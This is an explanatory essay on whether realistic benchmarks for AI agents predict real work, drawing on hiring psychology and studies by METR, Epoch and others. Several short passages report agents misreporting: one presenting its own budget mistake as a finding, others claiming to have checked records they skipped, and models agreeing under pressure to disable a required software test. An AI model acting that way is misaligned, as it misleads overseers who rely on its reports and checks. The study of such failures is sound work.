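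In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues kept the estimate of 0.33 for work samples but lowered the standard estimate for general ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, mainly by rejecting an adjustment for "range restriction". If an employer hires only high scorers, the people it hires have a narrow range of scores, which makes the correlation look weaker. Earlier reviewers had raised their estimates to compensate. But most of the studies tested people who already had the job and whose employers had not used the test to choose them, so hiring had done little to narrow their range of scores.

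| Method | What the applicant does | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers set questions | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | Answers questions about the subject matter of the job | 0.40 |
| Work sample | Performs part of the job | 0.33 |
| General ability test | Solves reasoning problems | 0.31 |
| Assessment center | Takes part in several simulated work exercises | 0.29 |
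| Situational judgment test | Chooses between responses to described situations | 0.26 |

The methods that most resemble the job are not at the top of this list, which makes it hard to argue that resemblance matters most. But the estimates come from different jobs and different people, so they don't prove that a knowledge test would predict better than a work sample for the same job. The figures for work samples also come almost entirely from current employees, who have practiced the job, so they may not hold for applicants.

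Abstract and lifelike tests may work best together. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated a validity of 0.63 for an ability test combined with a work sample, one of the three best pairs they examined. That figure depends on the older, higher estimates. The validity of two tests together is

R = √( (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) )

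where r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the tests and r₁₂ is the correlation between them, which Roth et al. put at 0.32. With the newer validities of 0.31 and 0.33, R is about 0.39. This is still better than either test alone, so an evaluator may gain more from adding a different kind of test than from making an existing one more lifelike.

### Experiments with more and less lifelike tests

Personnel psychologists call how closely a test reproduces the materials and responses of a job its fidelity. Varying a test's fidelity is more informative than comparing averages from different jobs, which can't isolate the effect of realism.

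In 1990, Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter tested a low-fidelity simulation. They gave about 120 telecommunications managers written descriptions of situations at work, each with five possible responses, and asked which response they would be most and least likely to make. The scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.28 to 0.37. *Further studies of the low-fidelity simulation* (Motowidlo and Tippins, 1993) found a lower average of 0.25. Tests of this kind became known as situational judgment tests. Sackett and colleagues cite an average uncorrected correlation of 0.20 for them, compared with 0.26 for work samples, so having people do the work instead of reading about it seems to improve prediction slightly.

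*Can we get away with using lo-fi assessment to recruit advanced positions?* (2011) summarizes a study that used both written and live simulations and found even less difference between them. Supervisors rated people's performance after a year in the job. The written situational judgment test and the live simulations each explained about 6% more of the variation in performance than a knowledge test did.

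More fidelity can help when it adds information that the job requires people to use. Lievens and Sackett (2006), in *Video-based versus written situational judgment tests*, gave 1,159 students a situational judgment test about dealing with people on video, and gave 1,750 others a written version with the same words. The video version predicted interpersonal performance better and correlated less with cognitive ability, probably because it included tones of voice and facial expressions and reduced the advantage of good readers. The students did not find the video version significantly more relevant, so people's impressions of a test may not show which version predicts better.

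Removing realistic details from a test sometimes makes little difference to people's scores. In *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues deleted the descriptions of the situations and left only the possible responses. For 43% to 71% of the questions, depending on the study, scores did not change significantly. When the researchers asked participants to think aloud, those who scored well without the descriptions relied on general rules about which responses are effective, such as that listening works better than shouting in a conflict.

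In the first study, about 220 people took each version, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than about 9 percentage points on a single question. They also measured people's scores but not how well those scores predicted performance at work. The situations seemed to matter more when questions tested job knowledge or offered responses that suited only particular circumstances. Most agent tasks are probably more like these questions, because the right action depends on the files and instructions in the environment.

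A similar check would be useful for agents. An evaluator could remove the background story, the simulated company or the irrelevant files from a task and see whether agents' success rates change. If the rates stay the same, those details may make the task look realistic without affecting what it measures.

### Physical and psychological fidelity

These results are mixed partly because a test can resemble a job in two ways. Physical fidelity is how closely the test reproduces the job's equipment, materials and surroundings. Psychological fidelity is how much of the same knowledge, judgment and behavior it requires. For the sales report, an exact copy of the company's accounting software would have high physical fidelity. A plain text exchange in which the employee must notice that two departments define "sales" differently would look less like the office, but it could require more of the judgment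 the job requires.

Tests with high physical fidelity barely predicted earnings in a 1971 study by Inskeep, which Smith describes. Sewing machine operators took three timed tests that closely copied parts of their work. In one, they sewed along a pattern on a standard production machine set to a lower speed. In another, they threaded ten needles, and in the third, they clipped together pairs of cloth rectangles. Their employer paid them by the piece, so faster operators should have earned more, but the correlations between their test times and their earnings were only −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08.

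Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance. The tests may also have copied the movements but left out what distinguished good operators from bad ones, such as keeping up the pace all day. In an agentic evaluation, realistic email software and plausible company names mostly provide physical fidelity. They may help make a test believable, but they are weak evidence that the agent faces the same decisions as a worker.

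### The case for artificial tests

Some tests are useful because they are artificial. In a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments aren't meant to predict everyday behavior, so they don't need to resemble everyday life. They may instead test a theory or show that something can happen. One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a soft cloth "mother" even when a wire one provided the milk. Monkeys in the wild have neither, but the experiment was strong evidence against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them.

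A crude test can likewise show that a model can exploit a particular security flaw, even if the test resembles nobody's job. Artificial conditions also make failures easier to interpret. For this reason, Barres and colleagues accept that measuring technical ability can require holding organizational conditions constant, although they want more tests of organizational difficulty.

Mook's defense doesn't cover tests meant for prediction, which are useful only if results from artificial settings hold elsewhere. Gregory Mitchell's 2012 article *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* examined how often they do. It used 217 comparisons between laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses and found a correlation of about 0.64. Results about work and organizations carried over most reliably, while those from social psychology most often changed direction. Large effects carried over better than small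 ones. This suggests that artificial tests may predict well in some areas and badly in others, and that evaluators can't tell which without checking.

A compromise is to copy only the important features of the target work, a possibility Daniel Filan raised in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with one of METR's researchers. For example, one METR task is to find two inputs for which an altered version of an old scrambling algorithm gives the same output. The details of this task have little in common with AI research, but it may require some of the same persistence and technical knowledge.

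Rein said that tests isolating one skill measure it precisely, but success on a real task, such as fixing an actual software issue, is easier to interpret. Rein was pessimistic about isolating skills because neural networks are inconsistent but still often capable of impressive things, and preferred broader tests that are relevant to decisions about deployment and safety. METR had also tried measuring a simpler feature, the number of actions a task requires, but didn't learn much from it.

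Filan offered an analogy from the history of thermometers. To find water's true boiling point, a scientist removed air bubbles and used the smoothest possible container, but the water heated far above 100°C without boiling. Steam had a steadier temperature because ordinary air contains dust. AI performance might likewise be more regular across many messy tasks than on purified ones, though an analogy is only weak evidence.

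The disagreement depends partly on how much evaluators know. If they knew which features affect agents, they could copy those and leave out the rest. Rein pointed out that nobody fully understands when and why AI systems succeed, which makes tasks taken from real work more valuable. A whole task may include an important feature that no designer would have thought to add, though the evaluator still won't know which feature that was.

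### Changing one condition at a time

Evaluators can find out which features matter by changing one and keeping the rest of the task the same. In τ²-bench, agents succeeded less often when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone. More realistic conditions don't always make a task harder for an agent. METR found that scrambled file names slowed people down but not o1.

Several experiments have changed only what the agent is told. Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), in *Saving SWE-Bench*, studied how developers write to a coding assistant and reworded the formal issues in several benchmarks to match. The original wording overestimated some models' success by more than 50% on public benchmarks, but the overestimate on a private benchmark was only about 10% to 16%. One possible reason is that models had seen the public issues in training, in which case the rewording also removed a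 cue that helped them recall the answers.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from issues in SWE-bench Verified and compared agents that could ask a simulated user for the missing information with agents that couldn't. Being able to ask improved performance by up to 74%, so the effect of an ambiguous request depends heavily on whether someone can clarify it. The lower scores on GDPval's shortened prompts are hard to interpret because agents in GDPval have nobody to ask.

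In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) varied how an agent's teammates behaved. Their benchmark has 240 tasks, in which an agent works with one to four teammates played by other models or by a script. Each agent first tries the task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves alone count toward its score. It then does the task with teammates who all behave well, and again with a scripted teammate who causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. These problems lowered the 19 models' scores by 20 to 47 percentage points.

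Workload also affected the results. Some tasks test whether an agent notices something nobody has asked it to do, such as placing an absent colleague's order before prices rise. Three leading models acted in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones, when they had their own work and routine messages kept arriving. A benchmark that gives agents one task at a time would not show this difference.

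A further experiment separated the effect of a team's size from the effect of its pressure. When one teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22% of runs. It agreed in 43% when fifteen more teammates supported the request, but in 8% when those fifteen were neutral. A larger team did not by itself make the model more likely to agree, so a designer who added neutral teammates for realism would have reached the wrong conclusion about pressure.

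Some test conditions have little effect on an agent's behavior until they reach a certain level. Wu and colleagues had agents review their teammates' records, one of which concealed a forbidden change. They counted how often an agent checked only some of the records, missed the problem and still made a claim about all of them. Two Claude models never did this with one or four teammates, but did it in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra checked all sixteen records every time. A test with four teammates would have shown no difference between these models.

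### Why scores can change while rankings stay the same

Wu and colleagues also compared tasks by origin. They had built 94 tasks from real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. On average, models scored 10.7 percentage points lower on theाtasks from benchmarks and datasets, but they ranked almost identically on both sets. Across 25 configurations of the 19 models, the correlation was 0.99 between the scores and 0.92 between the rankings (Kendall's τ), so only about 12 of the 300 pairs of configurations changed order from one set to the other.

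A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent's chance of success is

p = σ(a − d)

where a is the agent's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and σ is the function that METR uses to turn a number into a probability. Agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks and agent B on 60%. If a realistic condition adds 1 to the difficulty for both agents, their success rates fall to about 60% and 36%. Both scores are much lower, but A is still ahead.

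The order changes only if the condition affects the agents differently. If it adds 2.5 to the difficulty for A and 1 for B, A falls to about 25% and B leads with 36%. A's initial lead is equivalent to about 1 unit of difficulty, so the order reverses only if the condition adds over 1 unit more for A than for B. Agents with similar scores therefore switch places most easily.

The correlation of 0.99 is less surprising than it seems, because the overall scores ranged from 19% to 82%. Over such a wide range, two tests can correlate strongly while disagreeing about models that are close together. Wu and colleagues also put both sets of tasks into the same kind of scripted team, so the sets differed mostly in origin. Their result suggests that tasks needn't come from real records to rank models well, but it doesn't show that the conditions of work are unimportant. The difference in difficulty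 may also reflect subject matter rather than origin, because the hardest tasks were negotiations and team decisions, which came from existing datasets.

Changing the conditions had more effect on rankings. With well-behaved teammates, Grok 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92%, a gap that could be due to chance. When a teammate caused a problem, Sonnet scored 65% and Grok scored 56%. Nearly all the leading models did well in the easier condition, which left little room for their scores to differ.

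Agreement between two tests also isn't evidence that either predicts real work. Smith reports that Robertson and Kandola, who studied hiring tests, found a median correlation of 0.75 between decision-making exercises and performance in assessment centers. They warned that such figures may measure reliability rather than validity, because both tests are simulations. Two benchmarks could likewise rank agents identically and both leave out something that matters at work.

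Whether a change in scores matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between two agents mainly needs to know which is better, so it can use an unrealistically easy or hard test as long as the test includes the conditions that affect the agents differently. A company deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised needs to know how often the agent will fail. Forecasts of automation and safety limits on dangerous abilities also depend on the level of performance, which a test can get wrong even if it ranks every model correctly.

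Hiring research offers little help in interpreting the absolute level of a score. Adding 20 points to every applicant's score would not change the correlation between scores and job performance, so even a perfect correlation would not mean that someone who scores 80% on a test can do 80% of the job. Employers can usually accept this because they are choosing among applicants. Evaluators who want to read an agent's score as a success rate have to compare it with success rates in real work.

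## Do agents' test scores predict their performance in real work?

To check whether a benchmark score predicts an agent's performance at work, researchers also have to measure that performance. Psychologists call the difficulty of choosing and measuring such an outcome the "criterion problem". They have struggled with it when studying people, and it also limits what the first studies of AI agents can show.

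### What counts as good performance

A manager could judge an employee who writes the monthly sales report by how many reports arrive on time, how many errors they contain, or how useful the sales director finds them. Each measure misses part of the job and depends partly on things the employee doesn't control. A report may be late because a colleague sent a file late, and the director may like a report because sales went up.

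Most hiring studies use a supervisor's overall rating instead, but supervisors often disagree. In a 1996 review, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found that such ratings had an average reliability of 0.52. They also found that supervisors were more consistent with themselves than with each other, so a study that checks only each supervisor's own consistency will overestimate how reliable its ratings are.

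Experts who judge research seem to be about as inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Half of the variation in scores was subjective, which implies a reliability of about 0.5, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers.

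AI agents rarely hold jobs where a supervisor could rate their performance, so researchers have used substitutes for supervisor ratings, such as whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code, how an expert grades its work, or how much time it saves.

### Attenuation and range restriction

Random errors in either measure make a correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists call this attenuation:

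observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose agents' true benchmark ability and true job performance correlate at 0.80. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and a single supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.52) ≈ 0.55. Averaging two supervisors' ratings would raise it to about 0.63. Even a perfect test would correlate at only √0.52 ≈ 0.72 with one supervisor's ratings. A correlation of 0.55 is hard to interpret unless researchers have also measured how reliable their measure of job performance is.

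The formula covers only random errors, not consistent ones such as those from the overly strict software tests that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks.

Range restriction also weakens a correlation when a study includes only agents with similar scores. The size of the effect depends on how much the spread of scores has narrowed:

restricted correlation = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by the standard deviation in the full group. If scores and job performance correlate at 0.90 across several years of models, and the current leading models' scores vary only a quarter as much, the correlation among the leaders will be about 0.46. (The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere.)

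So a benchmark can track progress over several years and still be little help in choosing between the best current models. The high correlation across years is also weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so almost any test of ability would correlate with their performance at work.

### Best performance and usual performance

A test can also predict poorly because it measures what someone can do at their best, while the job depends on what they usually do. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' performance in a short test, when they knew they were being assessed, with their performance in everyday work, and found that the two were only weakly related. Both measures could be accurate, because a cashier who is fast for a few minutes may not keep up that pace all week.

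For AI agents, much of this difference comes from how people set them up. An evaluator who chooses the best prompt and software, allows a large budget and counts a success in any of several attempts measures something close to best performance. An office worker who types a request once and uses whatever comes back gets something closer to usual performance. The gap can be large. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra solved far more tasks at least once in three runs than it solved in all three.

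Studies of real work can measure the most that agents can do or how well they do in everyday use. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit, so they told the agents how reviewers would grade them and extended the deadline by a day. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday use. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks from his own work, trying to get AI agents to do them roughly as he would normally use them.

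Although models had already matched professionals on GDPval, none of the results was good enough for Ho to use. One agent built a working website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions differed from the official version's. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on an article it had written, but would still have preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. An agent copying another article to the publishing platform Substack made up the footnotes.

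Ho chose tasks that he expected to be hard for AI, so the three failures don't show how much of the job agents could do. The agents also date from early 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

### Predicting success on METR's own software

Kwa and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving agents issues from METR's own software. The agents' success matched the time-horizon formula's predictions when these were based on how long outside contractors took, but not when they were based on the maintainers' much shorter times.

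The predicted success rate depends heavily on whose completion time is used. For an agent with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, the formula predicts a success rate of 82% on an issue that a maintainer resolves in 10 minutes. If the time comes from a contractor who needs 50 minutes for the same issue, the prediction falls to 54%, and if the contractor needs three hours, it falls to 28%.

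This is evidence that performance on METR's benchmark tasks predicts agents' success on real issues, provided the human times come from people who are new to the project. An employer who used its experienced staff's times would expect too much of agents. The evidence is limited because Kwa and colleagues used a small set of issues from a single organization, and software tests can't show whether a maintainer would have wanted the code.

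### Passing the tests and being accepted

METR's study of maintainers' decisions is the most direct test of a benchmark, because the same work received both a benchmark score and a human judgment. Five models attempted 95 issues from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. 56% of their attempts passed the automatic tests, but maintainers accepted only about 21% of all attempts. Maintainers also accepted only 68% of human-written fixes, and dividing by that share raises the models' acceptance rate to a little over 30%.

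METR counted every fix that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such fixes for 27 issues, and they found that valid fixes had failed the tests on only one issue. Overly strict tests therefore explain little of the gap in this sample, although OpenAI's engineers found many more faulty tests among the issues that models repeatedly failed.

The adjustment for inconsistent maintainers is less certain. The 68% comes from 47 human-written fixes, so with sampling error alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted acceptance rate would then be between about 26% and 38%, still far below 56%. METR didn't include this uncertainty in its margins of error.

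The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI-written fixes as often as human-written ones, and it doesn't correct for bad fixes that they wrongly accept. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing software tests, which favored the agents because real projects often require such tests.

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

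Whether the gap is growing matters for forecasts of AI progress, but these results are compatible with a growing, constant or shrinking gap. Acceptance rates rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), a difference that was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the leading model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, acceptance improved faster than the scores did.

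### Equal index scores and unequal work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but Fable scored higher on real tasks from Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) gave six models these tasks and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

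The index predicted the November result badly, but it had predicted the October result well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two models' index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

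Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index by November. Both companies' models gained about 8 to 10 points on the index, but if the two rounds of staff tasks are comparable, only Anthropic's models improved on those tasks.

A single total score may hide differences that matter at work. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra already had this pattern of scores in October, when the two models tied on the staff tasks.

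Chance may also have contributed. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so a 17-point gap would be slightly less than two standard errors. Comparing only leading models restricts the range of index scores, so the index could still predict very well which of two models from different years would do better at Epoch.

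The staff scores are averages of how many requirements an agent met, so they don't measure the share of work it could take over. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time, or about 1% of the time if the chance for each were 65%. Real requirements aren't independent, but an agent can still have a high average score while producing very little work that an employer would accept.

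One missed requirement can also spoil the rest of an agent's work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A person would have had to notice the mistake before the rest of the work was useful.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates making these charts. Removing tasks that agents can already do focuses the evaluation on the remaining work, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work agents can handle.

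### Research graded by the people who did it first

Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. To avoid the inconsistency of peer review, Kirgis and colleagues had the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, grade the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS. The original authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and both scores mean rejection.

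The two agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their judgment was much worse. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both abandoned ambitious ideas because of small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

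The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. The built-in review tool never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software produced similar failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the grades don't show what current agents can do.

The original authors knew the subject far better than most conference reviewers would have, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Each of the two papers received only one set of grades, which is too little data to estimate how reliable the grades are. The scores were so low that moderate bias probably didn't change the decisions.

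By contrast, agents have beaten human experts at some automatically scored research tasks, such as optimizing the training of small language models. The contrast suggests that high scores on such tasks may not carry over to open-ended research. But Kirgis and colleagues didn't test the same agents on both kinds of task, so they couldn't measure how well scores on one predict performance on the other.

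In their survey, twelve collaborators who hadn't yet seen any results gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. People who know AI research well can therefore misjudge which features of real work will cause agents trouble, and a realism rating based on their judgments could give weight to the wrong features.

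### How much AI speeds up developers

Other studies measure what happens when people use AI in their own work. METR had experienced open-source developers choose tasks, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown surprised many experts, including METR's researchers, because the best models could already resolve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It is a little less surprising given the later finding that maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests.

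METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for which the developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

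METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because people avoided working without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The tasks that AI would have helped with most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the true speedup was probably larger than the trial measured. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers more likely to decline or hold back tasks.

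Measuring time had become harder too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it unclear how long each task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with AI than without it, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that avoids several of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

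This figure compares one AI model with another, so it isn't comparable to the earlier estimates of the effect of using AI at all. Holding the task fixed also made the pilot somewhat less realistic. Developers in the earlier trials worked on issues that needed resolving in their own projects, while the pilot's participants had a single numerical goal, which is the kind of task that agents tend to do well.

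Faster coding may not lead to equally large gains for an employer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using data on 300 million work events at 718 firms. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry over to the firms' software output. With agents, code reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

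That finding complicates the use of accepted code as a criterion. The number of changes a firm accepts depends on its reviewers' time as well as the quality of the code. An agent could write better code and still see fewer of its changes accepted if it produced more than reviewers could check.

### Which studies test a benchmark?

A study tests whether a benchmark predicts real performance only if it compares the benchmark's scores, or predictions based on them, with results in the target work. A study can also test the model by giving an agent real work and reporting how well it did. The result is useful to an employer, but it doesn't show whether a benchmark would have predicted it.

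| Study | Outcome measured | Does it test a benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Success on issues from METR's own software | Yes, against predictions from time horizons |
| METR, maintainers' decisions | Whether maintainers would accept a fix | Yes, against the automatic score for the same fix |
| Hong | Share of an employee's standard met | Partly, against the index scores of leading models |
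| Kirgis and colleagues | Original authors' grades | No |
| METR, developer trials | Time that people take to finish tasks | No |
| Chen and Stratton | Coding activity and software output | No |

The Remote Labor Index falls between the two kinds of study because it is a benchmark, but its evaluators judge work as a client would. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of its freelance projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. Researchers could check whether the same models' scores on cheaper benchmarks predict these results, although the evaluators are not clients spending their own money.

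The comparisons that do test benchmarks cover few models. If the scores and work results of five models correlated at 0.80, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99, so the result would be compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. METR's study of maintainers compared hundreds of individual fixes, which is enough to show that the scores were too high but not how well they rank models.

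None of these studies tested whether benchmarks rated more realistic are better at predicting job performance. METR came closest by comparing its messiness scores with agents' success, but it measured that success on other test tasks rather than real work.

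## How could a realism rating be built, checked and validated?

Researchers need a consistent way to rate realism before they can test whether more realistic benchmarks better predict performance at work. No one has yet built and validated such a rating for agent tasks, but psychologists have standard methods for most of the steps involved.

| Step | Established practice | Proposal for agent tasks |
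|---|---|---|
| Describe the work | Sample it through diaries, observation or records | Rate real tasks and test tasks on the same scales |
| Choose what to rate | Start from theory and ask experts what is essential | Ignore which features trouble current models |
| Write the scales | Describe each level in words | Give each condition of work its own scale, with no total |
| Check the raters | Train them and have them rate independently | Hide model scores and where each task came from |
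| Test the ratings | See whether they improve predictions in new data | Use later models, and matched pairs of test and workplace tasks |

### Sampling the target work

The evaluator should define the target work precisely enough to sample it. "Office work" is too vague, but "financial reporting at companies with 50 to 500 employees" would be specific enough. Workers could keep diaries of their tasks, or the evaluator could take tasks from emails and project records. Diaries depend on what people remember and are willing to write down, while records leave out conversations and anything a company won't share. Collecting both for the same weeks would show roughly how much each misses.

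The sampling method also affects which tasks appear. If an app asks workers at random times what they are doing, an eight-hour task is 16 times as likely to come up as a half-hour one. Weighting each task by 1 divided by its length corrects this. The uncorrected sample describes a typical hour of work rather than a typical task, and may be more useful for studying automation.

### Conditions and levels

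The conditions to rate should come from theories of work and from watching people do the job, not from current models' weaknesses, which later models may not share. A first list could have six conditions:

| Condition | Where it comes from | What would raise it in the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the request | Research on role ambiguity | The director asks only for "the sales figures" |
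| Lack of a known method | Perrow's analyzability | Nobody has combined these files before |
| Ambiguity of the standards | Breaugh and Colihan's facets | The director may prefer exact figures or punctual ones |
| Dependence on other people | Thompson's forms of dependence | Colleagues have the files |
| Change during the work | Wood's dynamic complexity | A colleague doesn't reply and needs a reminder |
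| Cost of mistakes | Observation of the job | The report goes straight to investors |

Barres and colleagues separate the structure of work from the mechanisms organizations use to cope with it. The scales should describe only the structure, because two companies may handle the same dependence differently, one with weekly meetings and the other with a shared spreadsheet.

Each scale needs a description of every level. Dependence on other people could have these five:

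| Level | What the worker needs from others |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because everything is in the request or its attachments |
| 2 | Nothing directly, but the worker has to search shared files or systems |
| 3 | One reply from one person |
| 4 | One reply each from two or more people |
| 5 | Repeated exchanges, because one person's answer changes what the worker has to ask |

The rater gives a task the highest level that occurs anywhere in it. The sales report is at level 1 if it needs only one file and that file comes with the request, and at level 4 if three colleagues each have one of the files it needs. If a test of the level 4 report puts all three files in the agent's folder, the test is at level 1, three levels below the real task.

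A test is realistic on this scale if it matches the work, not if it scores high. One way to compare a whole benchmark with a sample of work is to add up the smaller of the two shares at each level:

overlap = min(w₁, b₁) + min(w₂, b₂) + … + min(w₅, b₅)

Here w is the share of work tasks at a given level and b is the share of benchmark tasks at that level. Suppose the shares at levels 1 to 5 are 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 10% for work tasks, and 70%, 25%, 5%, 0% and 0% for benchmark tasks. The overlap is 20 + 25 + 5 = 50%. Raising every benchmark task to level 5 would reduce the overlap to 10%.

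### Why the ratings should not become a total

Adding the six ratings together, as METR did with its factors, would be simpler. Whether the total makes sense depends on how the items relate to what they measure. In a "reflective" measure, one underlying quality causes all the answers, so they should rise and fall together. For example, people who feel they have autonomy at work tend to agree both that they do the job in their own way and that they make their own decisions.

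In a "formative" measure, the items make up the thing measured and needn't be related to each other. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, give the example of measuring stress by asking about events such as job loss, divorce and a death in the family. They suggest imagining a change in the thing measured. If some item scores could stay the same, the measure is formative. Messiness meets this test, because a task can become messier when its environment starts to change by itself, without its scoring becoming any less automatic.

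Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently items go together, is therefore the wrong check for a messiness score. If METR's 16 factors had an average correlation of 0.02, alpha would be about 0.25, but that would be no reason to reject the score. Dropping the factors least related to the others would raise alpha but also remove part of what METR wanted to count. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* reports a negative alpha for an index of eight barriers to reporting side effects, and treats the figure as meaningless rather than as evidence of a bad questionnaire.

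Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, warns against using this argument to excuse a low alpha, which doesn't prove that a measure is formative because the items may simply be poor. Edwards's deeper objection is that a total of distinct things has no clear meaning. Survey designers avoid asking for a single rating of someone's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, and adding up three separate ratings creates the same ambiguity.

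Even with equal weights, conditions whose ratings vary more have more influence on the total. Suppose two unrelated conditions count equally, but ratings of one have a standard deviation of 1.5 levels and ratings of the other 0.5. The first condition accounts for 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25) = 90% of the variance in the total.

Many researchers accept formative totals, especially for summarizing something too broad for one question. But the conditions may affect agents differently. Barres and colleagues point out that someone may be good at gathering information from different sources but unable to balance competing interests. An evaluator who needs one number for a particular decision can still calculate a total, as long as the weights are public.

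### Asking experts what is essential

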